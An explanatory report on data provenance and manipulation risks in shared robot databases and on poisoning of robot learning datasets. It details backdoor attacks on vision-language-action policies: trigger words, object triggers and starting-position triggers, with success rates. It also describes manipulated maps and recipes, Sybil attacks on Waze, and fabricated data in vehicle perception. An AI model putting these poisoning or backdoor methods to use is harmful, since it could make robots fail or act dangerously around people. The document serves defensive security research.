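# Trust and provenance for shared robot learning databases, and the risk of manipulated training data

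## What shared robot databases hold and how robots learn from them

A shared robot repository stores data or knowledge that its contributors, who may be people, organisations or robots, upload for others to download. It may hold maps of buildings, models of objects, descriptions of tasks, or recordings of robots at work. Sharing saves each contributor from collecting the same material again, which takes hardware and many hours of human labour. It also means that a robot's behaviour depends partly on files that strangers supplied. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for adding or altering training data to make the system trained on it behave as the manipulator wants. How much a manipulator can influence robots depends on what the repository holds and how robots use it.

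RoboEarth, an early example, aimed to create a web-style database of knowledge that robots could reuse whatever their hardware, according to *Connecting robots world-wide*, the European Union's CORDIS record of the project. Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) explained the idea in *A World Wide Web for Robots* with a hospital scenario. A service robot, robot A, has a program for serving a drink to a patient. It finds the bottle on a cupboard, drives there, grasps it, finds the patient in bed and hands over the bottle. Along the way it corrects its map, notes where objects stand, logs which attempts worked, and asks a person for help when it gets stuck. Then it uploads what it has gathered.

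Later, robot B has to serve a drink in a different room, a task it has never done. It queries the database and downloads robot A's knowledge. Because the rooms and possibly the robots differ, robot B can use this knowledge only as a starting point. The bottle is probably on the cupboard, the patient is probably in bed, and driving around the bed worked last time.

### RoboEarth's layers and contents

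RoboEarth had three layers. The server layer held the database and services that drew inferences from it. The middle layer was generic software that ran on each robot. It turned downloaded task descriptions into steps, combined downloaded maps with the robot's own sensor readings, and helped turn new experience into entries for upload. The third layer contained each robot's own skills, such as grasping or moving to a place, behind a common interface. Two robots with different kinds of drive could therefore follow the same instruction to move to a bottle, each using its own motor code.

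The database had three kinds of content.

- **Objects.** An entry combined a geometric model, images for recognising the object, and properties such as its size and the points at which to grip it.
- **Environments.** An entry held a map and the positions of objects in it, with the time at which a robot last saw each one.
- **Action recipes.** An action recipe is a machine-readable description of a task as a sequence of steps, independent of a particular robot. The recipe for serving a drink had five: drive to the bottle, grasp it, drive to the bed, reach out over the bed, open the gripper. Grasping the bottle was a recipe in its own right, with smaller steps inside it.

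These entries had direct physical effects. In one of the group's experiments, a robot in a mock-up hospital room received a written command to serve a drink, with no prior knowledge of the room, the objects or the task. It downloaded the recipe, a map, the approximate positions of objects, and models of the cupboard, bed and bottle. The robot navigated with the map, took the grip point and a suitable force from the bottle model, and used the size of the bed to work out which floor space to avoid, including parts it had not yet seen.

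In 2013, Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues reported a clearer case of one robot depending on another's data in *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments*. A PR2, a research robot with two arms, had to open a cabinet whose door it had no information about. It estimated where the hinge was and how the door swung, and uploaded the result as part of the cabinet's model. An Amigo, a robot of a different make, then used the model to open a cabinet of the same type in another building. The Amigo's arm could not yield to the door's movement, so the robot could not have worked out the hinge itself and relied on the PR2's estimate.

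The server could also generate content. It could compute from many robots' logs how often a bottle stood on the cupboard and how often on the nightstand, and it could merge two recipes for the same goal into one with two branches. So an upload could influence entries its contributor had not written.

### How a robot checked a recipe

Before a robot used a recipe, RoboEarth's software compared the recipe's requirements with the robot's capabilities. Each robot had a model of itself that listed its parts, sensors and software; the PR2's listed 158 components. Each recipe listed its own requirements and inherited others from its general type of action. Any recipe that involved reaching, for example, required an arm that could move. The software collected the requirements of the recipe and all its steps, removed those the robot already met, and searched the database for the rest. In the drink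 experiment, the robots had every capability they needed but lacked recognition models for the bottle and the bed, which they downloaded.

The matching allowed some flexibility. If a recipe required an environment map and the database contained only maps made with laser scanners, the program could infer that these were a type of environment map, check that the robot had the right scanner, and select one. If no combination of recipe, models and maps met every requirement, the recipe was unsuitable for that robot.

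All of this checks whether a recipe is compatible with a robot, not whether the person who uploaded it was honest. Tenorth and colleagues wrote that the procedure could reveal missing components but could not guarantee that a task would succeed. A drink-serving recipe with the right requirements but a harmful place to release the bottle would have matched the same robots as the correct recipe.

### What the designers said about trust

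The RoboEarth researchers were aware of the problem and put it off. Waibel and colleagues expected a worldwide network to worsen existing legal, moral, privacy and safety problems and to create new ones. They judged these risks to be "currently dwarfed by the technical challenges" of building the network at all. For 2011 that was a defensible ranking, since the system had been through three laboratory demonstrations. (In one of them, robots took turns to improve a shared table of routes through a maze.)

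Two years later Tenorth and colleagues asked more specific questions, including whether a rating system based on robots' experiences could ensure the quality and safety of the database, and whether human moderators were needed. They wrote that the version at the time did not yet address these questions, and that a usable large-scale repository would need answers to at least many of them. They suggested that robots might rate downloads automatically and upload detailed records of how each task went. Such ratings would help against careless contributors, but less against dishonest ones, who could upload false ratings too.

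RoboEarth relied on the reasoning software KnowRob, whose tutorial *Exchange information via RoboEarth* gives some idea of everyday practice. The tutorial includes the commands for replacing a shared cabinet model and a shared map, each under the warning "DO NOT CALL!", because running them would spoil the entries for the next person to follow it. Each command ends with a free-text note, here "updated by PR2".

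The questions remained unanswered because the RoboEarth project ended. New Atlas reported that in the closing demonstration in January 2014, two robots mapped hospital rooms, a third took a patient's request for a drink, and a fourth used the shared maps to deliver it. The KnowRob page now carries a notice that RoboEarth has officially ended and that nobody maintains its code.

### From recipes to recorded demonstrations

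RoboEarth's recipes could only combine skills that the receiving robot already had. Tenorth and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their language, which described actions in symbols and could not convey motions, accelerations or forces. Today's large repositories store the motions themselves as episodes. An episode is a recording of one performance of a task, made up of camera frames, robot states such as joint positions, actions, and usually a written instruction. A person typically creates an episode by steering the robot by hand, for example by moving a small "leader" arm that a "follower" arm copies.

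Developers use episodes to train a policy, the learned function that turns what a robot observes into actions. The usual method is imitation learning. A training program gives the policy a recorded observation, compares the policy's output with the demonstrator's action, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) explains that with this method nobody has to define a numerical reward for good behaviour, and the robot doesn't have to do as much risky trial and error. The drawback is that training treats the demonstrator's action as correct, whatever it was.

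Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on episodes. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) designed SmolVLA, a small VLA, to run on ordinary computers. It joins a vision-language model to a second network, the action expert, which outputs a short sequence of upcoming actions.

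In the training procedure, known as flow matching, the program blends a recorded run of actions, A, with random noise, ε, to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. The action expert receives this blend, along with the features that the vision-language model has extracted from the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and predicts ε − A, the difference between the noise and the real actions. Its error is the squared distance between its prediction and ε − A, averaged over the training data. Once trained, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable run of actions is left.

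Only the recording A in this calculation carries information about what the robot should do. No term measures whether the action was safe or fitted the instruction. An episode in which the demonstrator deliberately does the wrong thing therefore trains the network in exactly the same way as one recorded in good faith. A later section covers experiments that test how many such poisoned demonstrations it takes to change a robot's behavior.

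### The size and make-up of episode repositories

The first very large pool of episodes came from research laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a single format, with more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot. Policies trained on the mixture improved the performance of several robots by drawing on data from other types. This transfer between robots was the project's aim, but it also means that a manipulated upload could affect machines quite unlike the one that recorded it.

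The team roughly converted every robot's actions to seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of its gripper. It did not align the coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could produce very different movements on different robots. Anyone looking for suspicious episodes in such a pool has to distinguish them from a lot of innocent variation.

Contributors to Open X-Embodiment were identifiable institutions. LeRobot, an open-source software library from the company Hugging Face, lets nearly anyone share robot data. Its users record episodes in a common format and publish them on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models and data. One of the arms it supports, the SO-100/101, costs about €225. Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 datasets in the format from more than 2,200 contributors as of September 2025.

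Most of these datasets are small. The SO-100 accounted for 5,161 datasets and 78,510 episodes, or about 15 episodes each. The Panda, an expensive arm common in laboratories, accounted for only 588 datasets but 926,776 episodes. So the repository contains a few large institutional collections and thousands of small ones from hobbyists, students and small teams.

Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review of open-source AI that the number of robotics datasets on the Hub grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, making robotics the site's largest dataset category. The 2025 figure covers robotics data in every format, so it is not a direct update of the LeRobot count.

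A single small dataset can be enough to train a policy for one task. Cadene and colleagues report good results from ACT, a popular lightweight method, with as few as 50 demonstrations. In a dataset that small, one bad demonstration is 2% of the data.

General-purpose policies need more data, and their developers merge many people's uploads. Shukor and colleagues pretrained SmolVLA on fewer than 30,000 episodes, all from public community datasets. They chose datasets by robot type, number of episodes, overall data quality and frame coverage. Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1*, a published part of that training set, contains data from 55 contributors. The most prolific contributor to Hugging Face's later and larger collection, *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, supplied 7.2% of its datasets. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a more recent VLA that also relies on community uploads, alongside laboratory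 data and new recordings.

Other projects merge large existing collections. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) presents DataPyramid, which converts six families of robot data to the LeRobot format and flags episodes that fail quality checks. In *RoboAtom*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) also relabel the merged data, dividing each episode into short segments and labelling them with a common vocabulary of 29 skills, such as "pick" and "place".

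| Collection | Drawn from | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA's pretraining data | 481 community datasets | 22,900 |
| Lerobot Community Datasets v3 | 791 datasets from 235 contributors | 50,622 |
| MolmoAct2's community data | 1,222 datasets from 377 users | 38,059 |
| DataPyramid | 1,721 repositories in six families | 972,324 |
| RoboAtom | 16 sources | 1.45 million |

Maintainers of community collections check mainly for faults that would crash or weaken training. The third community collection began with 851 datasets. Its maintainers removed those with missing video files or incompatible data types, and dealt with mismatched camera counts and timing errors. The MolmoAct2 team required a valid file structure and a suitable licence, excluded datasets recorded for evaluation, and filtered by an automatic quality score. That score is averaged over three sampled episodes per dataset, while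 the datasets that passed hold about 31 episodes on average. A dataset with 28 good episodes and three manipulated ones would have a fair chance of passing, and manipulated episodes might score highly anyway if they were well executed.

### Where data can change on its way to a robot

The simplest way to manipulate the data is to stage what gets recorded. A contributor can perform the task wrongly on purpose, or place a particular object in view whenever the robot does something harmful. The recording is still accurate, and no files need to be altered. A contributor can also edit the video or action values afterwards, or invent an entire episode.

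**Labelling.** A VLA learns what a demonstrated movement is for from the written instruction paired with it, so a false instruction teaches a false association even when the movement is harmless. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* documents a format that keeps a dataset's task descriptions in one file and numbers them, and episodes refer to their tasks by number. Changing one description in that file therefore relabels every episode that uses its number.

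Labels written in good faith are often poor too. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) lists empty instructions, single words such as "Up", and placeholders such as "task desc". The SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 teams therefore both had a vision-language model rewrite the instructions from sampled frames. This may happen to remove a manipulated phrase, but in both cases the model also received the original wording and could have carried it over. Rewriting also adds a model whose output the trainers have to trust.

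A single LeRobot command can record a set of episodes and upload them to the Hub under the contributor's account. The files pass through the contributor's computer, where malicious software could alter or replace them without the contributor's knowledge. Someone who has stolen the account's access token could do the same.

Files in a shared database can change after they arrive. Some contributors deleted data files by hand without updating the index, which broke the sequence of episodes, according to Hugging Face's 2025 guide. In the current format, many episodes share one large file, and separate metadata records where each begins and ends. Another small file holds the averages and ranges that training software uses to scale the data. Altering a value in that file could distort every action in the dataset without changing the recordings.

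People who download a dataset do not always record which version they used. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents a model that judges whether a robot has succeeded at its task, drew data from a merged repository without pinning a complete revision, and acknowledges that this limits exact reconstruction of the training data.

People who merge datasets convert formats, rename cameras and rewrite labels for thousands of episodes at a time. For example, Shukor and colleagues assigned each camera to a standard viewpoint by hand, because a name such as "laptop" could mean a view from above, from the side or from the wrist. A mistake or deliberate change made during merging affects more data than one made in a single contributor's upload.

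RoboAtom shows how labeling errors can spread. Human annotators correct the segments of a few reference episodes, and a program copies the boundaries to other performances of the same task. Wei and colleagues warn that an incorrect label or boundary in a reference can pass to many episodes and produce systematic errors. They inspected 20 episodes from each combination of dataset and robot type, and added several rounds of review by models and people. The errors they found were unintentional. Where the references for a task agreed with one another, 80.5% of the inspected episodes were fully correct, compared with 57.4% where they did not.

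**Training.** The developer chooses which episodes to include and how often each is used, which determines how much influence a contributor has on the trained model. In MolmoAct2's first training stage, 90% of the samples were robot data and 30% of that robot data came from the community, so community uploads made up roughly 27% of all samples. The developer can also add episodes that appear in no public dataset. LeRobot's software can stream data from the Hub during training, so the developer may have no local copy to examine if the policy later misbehaves.

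Published weights do not show what data a model was trained on. The MolmoAct2 team trained its own version of FAST, a component that converts movements into discrete symbols, because the training data for the available version was not fully documented.

Trained policies reach robots by the same route as the data. LeRobot users upload and download them on the Hub, and NVIDIA makes its GR00T 1.7 VLA available through LeRobot. Someone could replace a sound policy with a manipulated one at this stage without changing any training episodes. An owner who downloads only the weights, and perhaps trains them further on a few dozen demonstrations, has no episodes from the original training to inspect.

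## Manipulated maps, object models and task descriptions

A robot uses a downloaded map, object model or action recipe directly, without training on it first, so a false entry can affect the first robot that downloads it. The error is also easier to remove than one that a policy has learned, because correcting the entry fixes later downloads. Robots that keep an old copy still have the error. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that corrupted maps can outlast the original break-in and spread through shared repositories to other robots working in the same area.

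### False maps

If a shared map shows a blocked passage as free, the route planner sends the robot there. In most cases the robot's sensors detect the obstacle when it arrives, so it loses some time, finds another route and can upload a correction. The risk is greater where the sensors miss the hazard. For example, a laser scanner that sweeps at a single height may not detect a staircase going down.

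The opposite error does less damage but can last longer. If the map shows a free passage as blocked, robots plan around it, and none gets close enough to detect the error. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) examines a case in which a language model manages a robot team's shared record of its surroundings and accepts a message, written as if by someone in authority, that certain floor cells are blocked. The planner then treats those cells as blocked, although any robot that scans one can supply evidence that it is free.

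How much a robot can check depends on the type of map. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues explain in *The RoboEarth language* that robots exchanged occupancy grids, which divide the floor into free and occupied cells, as a "black box". A robot knew the map's type and location but could not reason about its contents. It could reason about the contents of a semantic map, which lists objects and their positions. If several maps covered the same place, RoboEarth retrieved all of them, so a false map would at least have arrived alongside any accurate ones.

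RoboEarth's time stamps let software treat older sightings of an object as less certain. An attacker could exploit this by giving a false position a recent time stamp, which would make it look more reliable than an accurate sighting from the week before.

None of this helps if the robot does not recheck an object before acting on its stored map. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a simulated household robot that stores a label for each object in a 3D map. A sticker with a misleading word caused the robot's image-recognition model to mislabel an object. The robot's planner relied on the stored label without rechecking it, so the robot picked up the wrong object. The false label came from the robot's own camera in this case, but a robot that relies on its stored map this much would rely on a downloaded label in the same way.

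### False object models

RoboEarth's drink-serving robot relied on a downloaded model to grip the bottle. If a robot calculates its grip force from the weight given in such a model, the bottle may slip when that weight is too low, and the robot could crush it when the weight is too high. A grip point near the neck could let a full bottle swing or tip.

Changing a measurement's unit would be enough to cause errors like these. RoboEarth's language let contributors label numbers with units, and the software converted them automatically. If a length of 0.4 metres were relabelled as 0.4 feet, the software would convert it to 12 centimetres instead of 40.

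Doors are a harder case because the robot may not be able to correct its movement along the way. In an earlier experiment like the one with the PR2 and the Amigo, Waibel and colleagues had a service robot open a cupboard door using another robot's measurements. The robot moved "open-loop", following a precomputed path without adjusting to touch feedback.

In an invented example, a door's handle is 40 centimetres from the hinge, but the model puts the hinge 10 centimetres too close to the handle. After a quarter turn around the false hinge, the gripper is only about 32 centimetres from the real one. The handle must stay 40 centimetres from the real hinge, so the gripper slips off or the robot strains the door and its own arm. Since robots could reuse a hinge position for any cabinet of the same type, one false entry could cause the same failure in many buildings.

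### False recipes

RoboEarth stored the order of a recipe's steps separately from the steps themselves. The recipe for moving an object had three steps (pick it up, carry it, put it down) and two statements about their order. An attacker could reverse one of these statements without changing any of the steps. If the drink-serving recipe were changed this way so that the gripper opened before the robot reached over the bed, the robot would drop the bottle on the floor.

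Removing a step can be just as effective. Without the step that opens the gripper, a robot reaching for the bottle would knock it over with a closed hand. The compatibility check collected requirements from all the steps, so a recipe with a missing step would have the same requirements or fewer, and could match more robots than the original. A change to the recipe for grasping a bottle would also affect every larger recipe that included it.

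Some of these errors would show up as failures, and the robot would ask a person for help. RoboEarth's software had no comparable way to recognise a recipe that ran without failing but did something harmful.

*Building Secure Robot Applications* (Finnicum and King, 2011) describes an imaginary downloadable app that makes a robot behave like a Labrador and fetch a ball. The app asks for permission to use the camera, wheels, arm and speakers, and the owner agrees but refuses internet access. The app waits until the camera sees a credit card. When the owner is out, it makes the robot pick up the telephone, dial a number and read the card details aloud. Each permission was reasonable for the advertised task. Finnicum and King suggest narrower rules, such as allowing the robot to speak only when its user is present. RoboEarth's compatibility check has the same weakness as the app's permissions.

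### A worked example: the shared maze

RoboEarth's first demonstration is simple enough that a reader can trace how an error would pass from one robot to the next. Waibel and colleagues marked out 48 square fields on a 6 by 8 metre floor and blocked some of them. Two types of robot took turns finding their way from a start field to a target. They shared a table that gave a value to each possible move from each field, with higher values for moves on better routes. The first robot moved at random until it reached the target, then updated the table and uploaded it. Each later robot downloaded the latest table, used it to choose its moves, and uploaded its own update. Eventually the values settled and all the robots took the shortest path.

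The robots used a method called Q-learning, which corrects values gradually. After a move, the robot compares the value in the table with what the move turned out to be worth, and closes part of the gap. The learning rate sets how much:

new value = old value + learning rate × (observed worth − old value)

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody planted false values in the real demonstration. At one junction, the correct turn has a value of 0.81. The wrong turn leads to the target by a longer route and has a value of 0.5. A manipulator uploads a table that gives the wrong turn a value of 5. Robots always choose the turn with the higher value. The planted value starts 4.5 too high, and with a learning rate of 0.5 each visit halves the error, so after n visits the value is 0.5 + 4.5 × 0.5ⁿ.

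| Visits so far | Value of the wrong turn | Next robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | Wrong |
| 1 | 2.75 | Wrong |
| 2 | 1.63 | Wrong |
| 3 | 1.06 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.78 | Correct |

The robots correct the table without anyone noticing the manipulation, but only after four of them have gone the wrong way. In a maze that wastes a few minutes, but if the wrong turn led to a staircase, the first mistake might destroy a robot.

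Planting a value of 50 instead of 5 gains the manipulator fairly little, because it causes eight wrong turns instead of four. Uploading repeatedly is more effective. A manipulator who restores the value to 5 after every four honest runs can keep every honest robot on the wrong route indefinitely while making only one upload in five. Checking for impossible values would make this harder. If reaching the target is worth 1 and every move carries a penalty, no honest value can be above 1, so the check could reject anything higher. A planted value of 1 causes only one wrong turn, so the manipulator would have to upload after every honest run.

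The manipulator could also undervalue the correct turn. Suppose the table gives the correct turn 0.1 and leaves the wrong turn at 0.5. The robots always take the wrong turn, so they never measure the correct one, and the error from a single false upload can last indefinitely. Only a robot that sometimes tries a move with a lower value would discover it. The same problem arises when a map shows a free passage as blocked.

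### Fake traffic on Waze and Google Maps

Crowdsourced traffic maps offer real-world evidence about this kind of manipulation. Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic from the positions its users' phones report. In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether software posing as phones could change Waze's map. To avoid affecting real drivers, they chose empty roads, worked mostly in the early hours, and stopped if a real user came near.

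The researchers ran Waze on simulated Android phones and supplied false GPS positions. One simulated phone could report an accident or a road closure at any of the more than 50 locations they tried. A false report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". One slow-moving fake car could make Waze show a traffic jam on an empty road.

Real drivers travelling at normal speed would contradict such a jam, so the team investigated how Waze combined conflicting reports. They sent groups of slow and fast fake cars past the same place and recorded the speeds on the map. The results fitted this formula:

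displayed speed = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) ÷ number of cars

With three cars at 10 miles per hour and two at 30, the average is 18, but the formula gives 13.2. The slow majority therefore has more influence than in an ordinary average. In a 50-minute test, three slow cars that returned every ten minutes kept a jam on the map despite two fast ones.

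Getting a majority took few computing resources, because the researchers replaced the simulated phones with short scripts that imitated the app's messages and ran 1,000 fake cars on one server. Google Maps also showed the false accidents, which it imported from Waze without verification, but not the false jams. The researchers informed both services and report that Waze made significant security improvements as a result, so the same methods may no longer work.

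Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, used a traffic simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, to estimate how fake users of a navigation app affect other drivers. Half the simulated vehicles used the app. Across 54 simulated attacks, fake users made up about 3% of the app's users but 76% of those on the targeted roads. Drivers whom the app rerouted took 20% longer on average over the changed part of their journey. One fake user was enough on an empty road, while three busier targets required between 4 and 12. According to the paper, once honest drivers avoid a road, fewer of them contradict the false reports, so the manipulator can manage with fewer fake users.

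The artist Simon Weckert did something similar in Berlin using real phones. In a video he published in 2020, he pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through the streets, which made Google Maps show a traffic jam. *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), his page about the work, explains that such a jam can send cars down another street. He told Android Authority, in *One year, 99 phones* (2020), that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, and that gathering them took over a year because he had to borrow or rent them. Others later produced a jam with as few as 20 phones. Google told ABC News (2020) that it appreciated "creative uses of Google Maps" because they helped improve the service.

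Weckert's phones reported their true locations, but Google wrongly concluded that they belonged to drivers stuck in traffic. Verifying each phone's location would therefore have detected the fake cars in the Waze experiments but not Weckert's handcart.

### False objects in data shared between vehicles

Vehicles that share sensor data are a closer parallel to robots, because their software uses the data to steer and brake. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange laser scans, or features computed from them, so that each can detect objects its own sensors cannot see. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested whether a single vehicle sending false data could make another detect a nonexistent car or miss a real one.

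The team ran 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five cooperating vehicles in each. Their methods succeeded in 86% to 99% of cases, although the standard for a fake car was low because any overlap between the detection and the intended position counted. The results also depended on what the vehicles shared. When they exchanged finished lists of detected objects, a report from one honest vehicle was enough to keep a real car on the list, so hiding one worked only 0.3% of the time, while adding a fake car worked 98.7% of the time.

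The researchers then recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and used it to recreate traffic situations with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. In one, Apollo stopped during a right turn to give way to a car that did not exist. In another, a vehicle pulling out of a parking space detected an approaching car too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

To detect such manipulation, the team had each vehicle share a map of the areas it saw as free or occupied. If a detected car stood in an area that another vehicle saw as free, the software raised an alarm. This caught 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it requires at least one honest vehicle that can see the place. Secure messaging does not solve the problem, because the dishonest vehicle can alter its data before sending it. Small changes are harder to detect. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication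 to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the apparent positions of real cars by up to half a metre per frame. Existing checks caught fewer than 13% of these attacks, while their check caught 58% to 84%.

### What carries over to robot repositories

None of these experiments involved a robot repository, but local influence probably matters there too. A manipulator needs a large share only of the uploads about one road, room or object. This may be easier to achieve in a repository than on Waze. A cabinet model might have a single contributor, and the robots in the maze always used the latest table, so in neither case would a manipulator have to outnumber honest contributors.

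False entries in a shared robot database would not be corrected as quickly as false traffic jams on Waze, which disappeared within two to five minutes once the measured speed returned to normal, and within half an hour if nobody drove past. A hinge position has no natural expiry date, and only a robot that needs to open that type of cabinet will test it. However, a robot's owner usually has time to try a new recipe in simulation or with an empty plastic bottle, while vehicles have to use shared data within about a tenth of a second.

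A robot can also compare some downloads with its own observations. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), drones build a shared 3D map while a manipulator operates several false identities. Existing mapping methods reject measurements that disagree, but the manipulator can make the false identities report matching measurements. Each honest drone therefore checks the data it receives against what its own sensors detect. This check suits walls and doorways, which a drone can see from a distance. However, a robot may not discover a wrong weight or hinge position until it has gripped the object, and it may have nothing to measure for an action recipe until it carries the recipe out.

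## Poisoned demonstrations in trained robot policies

Unlike a false map, a poisoned episode affects a robot only through training, where it is one recording among hundreds or thousands of clean ones. The clean episodes often outweigh it. The exception is the backdoor, a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, or trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word in the instruction, an object in front of the camera, or the arm's starting position.

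### Why a few episodes can be enough

Suppose a developer trains a policy to place a cup on a shelf. In the honest episodes, the demonstrators put the cup 0.8 metres along the shelf. A manipulator contributes 1% of the episodes, and these put it at 0.2 metres. If the policy averages the actions shown for this situation, it places the cup at

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794 metres

The attacker has moved the cup by 6 millimetres. Moving it halfway to the wrong place would take as many poisoned episodes as honest ones. A policy trained with flow matching instead learns the range of demonstrated actions and produces one of them. In the ideal case, it would put the cup in the wrong place about one time in a hundred, so the honest episodes still limit the damage.

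Now suppose that a toy duck stands on the shelf in every poisoned episode and in none of the honest ones. Only the poisoned episodes show what to do when there is a duck, and their average is 0.2 metres. Another ten thousand honest episodes without a duck would not change that average, but 30 honest episodes with a duck, combined with 10 poisoned ones, would raise it to 0.65 metres. The honest episodes still show the policy what to do when there is no duck, so a developer who tests it on an ordinary shelf finds nothing wrong.

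A real policy uses one network for all situations instead of keeping a separate average for each. The network has to learn from a few poisoned episodes that the duck matters, while the honest episodes keep adjusting the same parameters. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this interference in a VLA trained on 1% poisoned data. In 68% of the comparisons, the parameter changes that suited the poisoned episodes conflicted with those that suited the honest ones. The averaging argument therefore explains why honest data does not necessarily remove a backdoor, but finding how many poisoned episodes a network needs to learn one takes experiments.

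### What the manipulator controls

Published experiments differ widely in how much access they give the manipulator. A contributor to a shared repository can supply episodes but cannot control how a developer trains on them. Someone who controls training can also change how the program measures error, adjust parts of the model separately, and stop training when the backdoor works well. Only experiments that limit the manipulator to supplying data show what a manipulated upload can do.

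*BadVLA* (2025) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a robot policy, where the attacker controls training and has full access to the model. In simulation, the backdoored policies failed almost every task when a trigger such as a mug was in view. Without the trigger, policies built on one VLA succeeded at least 93% of the time. Those built on another succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for unaltered policies. The paper also tests an attacker who could only add data. That attack failed, and the resulting policies could not finish any task even without the trigger. This is probably because the added data paired the trigger with random actions, which gave the policy no consistent behaviour to learn. Later experiments succeeded by adding data alone.

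In five of those later studies, the attacker can tamper only with the training data. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, made a real robot arm stop working on command. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, made an arm drop what it was holding, and Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, made a range of tasks fail. Two other groups made the robot carry out a different task from the one in its instruction. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called GoBA, in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did it with one called BackdoorVLA, in *AttackVLA*.

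In every case, the trigger also has to be present once the robot is in use.

| Study | What the manipulator controls | Trigger when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Training data only | An invented word in the instruction |
| Xu and colleagues | Training data only | A mark or object in the camera's view, a word, or both |
| Guo and colleagues | Training data only | The arm's starting position |
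| Zhou and colleagues | Training data only | An object on the table |
| Li and colleagues | Training data only | An object on the table and a word in the instruction |
| *BadVLA* | Data and training | A mark or object in the camera's view |

The boundary between supplying data and controlling training is less clear in practice, because the researchers always ran the training themselves. Li and colleagues found that their backdoor first strengthened and then weakened during training. For each model, they chose a training length that balanced the strength of the attack against the cost of training. A real contributor could not make that choice, so some of their results may be better than a contributor could expect.

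All of these are experiments in which researchers poisoned their own training sets. Zhou and colleagues also published their poisoned demonstrations on the Hugging Face Hub, under the name BadLIBERO, so others could reproduce the results. Anyone who automatically merges datasets from the Hub would have to exclude BadLIBERO.

### Making a task fail

Bühler and Schutera's experiment, published in July 2026, used tools accessible to hobbyists: an SO-101 arm, LeRobot's recording software and the SmolVLA model. An operator steered the arm through 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. In each, the arm picked up a blue Lego brick from a random spot and placed it on a black square. The researchers used 320 episodes for training and held back 80 for testing.

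The poisoned episodes were edited copies of clean ones, so nobody had to record anything new. Each had an invented word, "!Imperio", added to its instruction, a single camera image repeated for the whole episode, and every recorded action replaced with one fixed arm position. SmolVLA was first trained on the clean episodes. Training then continued in three versions, with zero, one or three poisoned episodes added to the 320 clean ones.

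Each of the three models then made 120 attempts at the task on the real arm, 30 without the trigger word and 90 with it. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned episodes, or 0.9% of the training set, were enough to make the arm fail the task every time the word was present. It moved to the fixed position and stayed there instead. The word came first in the poisoned instructions, but in tests it worked just as well in the middle or at the end. The model's success without the word did not reveal the poisoning.

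When the instruction contained the word, the poisoned model succeeded in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for the model trained without poisoned data. The single poisoned episode accounts for this difference, which is 6 successes in 90 attempts against about 25. It does not account for the whole drop from the 50% that the poisoned model achieved without the word, because the unfamiliar word apparently confused the unpoisoned model too. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be luck, but the researchers trained only one model of each type, and another training run might have given a different figure.

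The way the arm failed also depended on the number of poisoned episodes. The researchers compared each model's predicted joint angles with the recorded ones in the 80 held-back episodes, on a scale where 1 was the closest match in the experiment and 0 the worst. With one poisoned episode, the score was 0.94 whether or not the word was present, so the arm still moved roughly as it should but missed. With three, the score fell to 0.17 when the word was present. One episode may only have worsened the confusion that the word already caused, while three taught the model something new.

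Bühler and Schutera acknowledge that the experiment covers only one task, one model, one trigger word and one robot. The harm was also mild, since an arm that stops moving is seldom dangerous. To use the backdoor, an attacker would have to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions.

Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and models on the same type of arm. They collected 100 episodes for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, and poisoned 10% of them. In the poisoned episodes, they gave the arm a slightly different starting position and reversed the recorded actions. When the arm started from that position, it failed the task in roughly 90% to 98% of trials across all five tasks and five types of policy. The success rate from the normal position fell by less than four percentage points.

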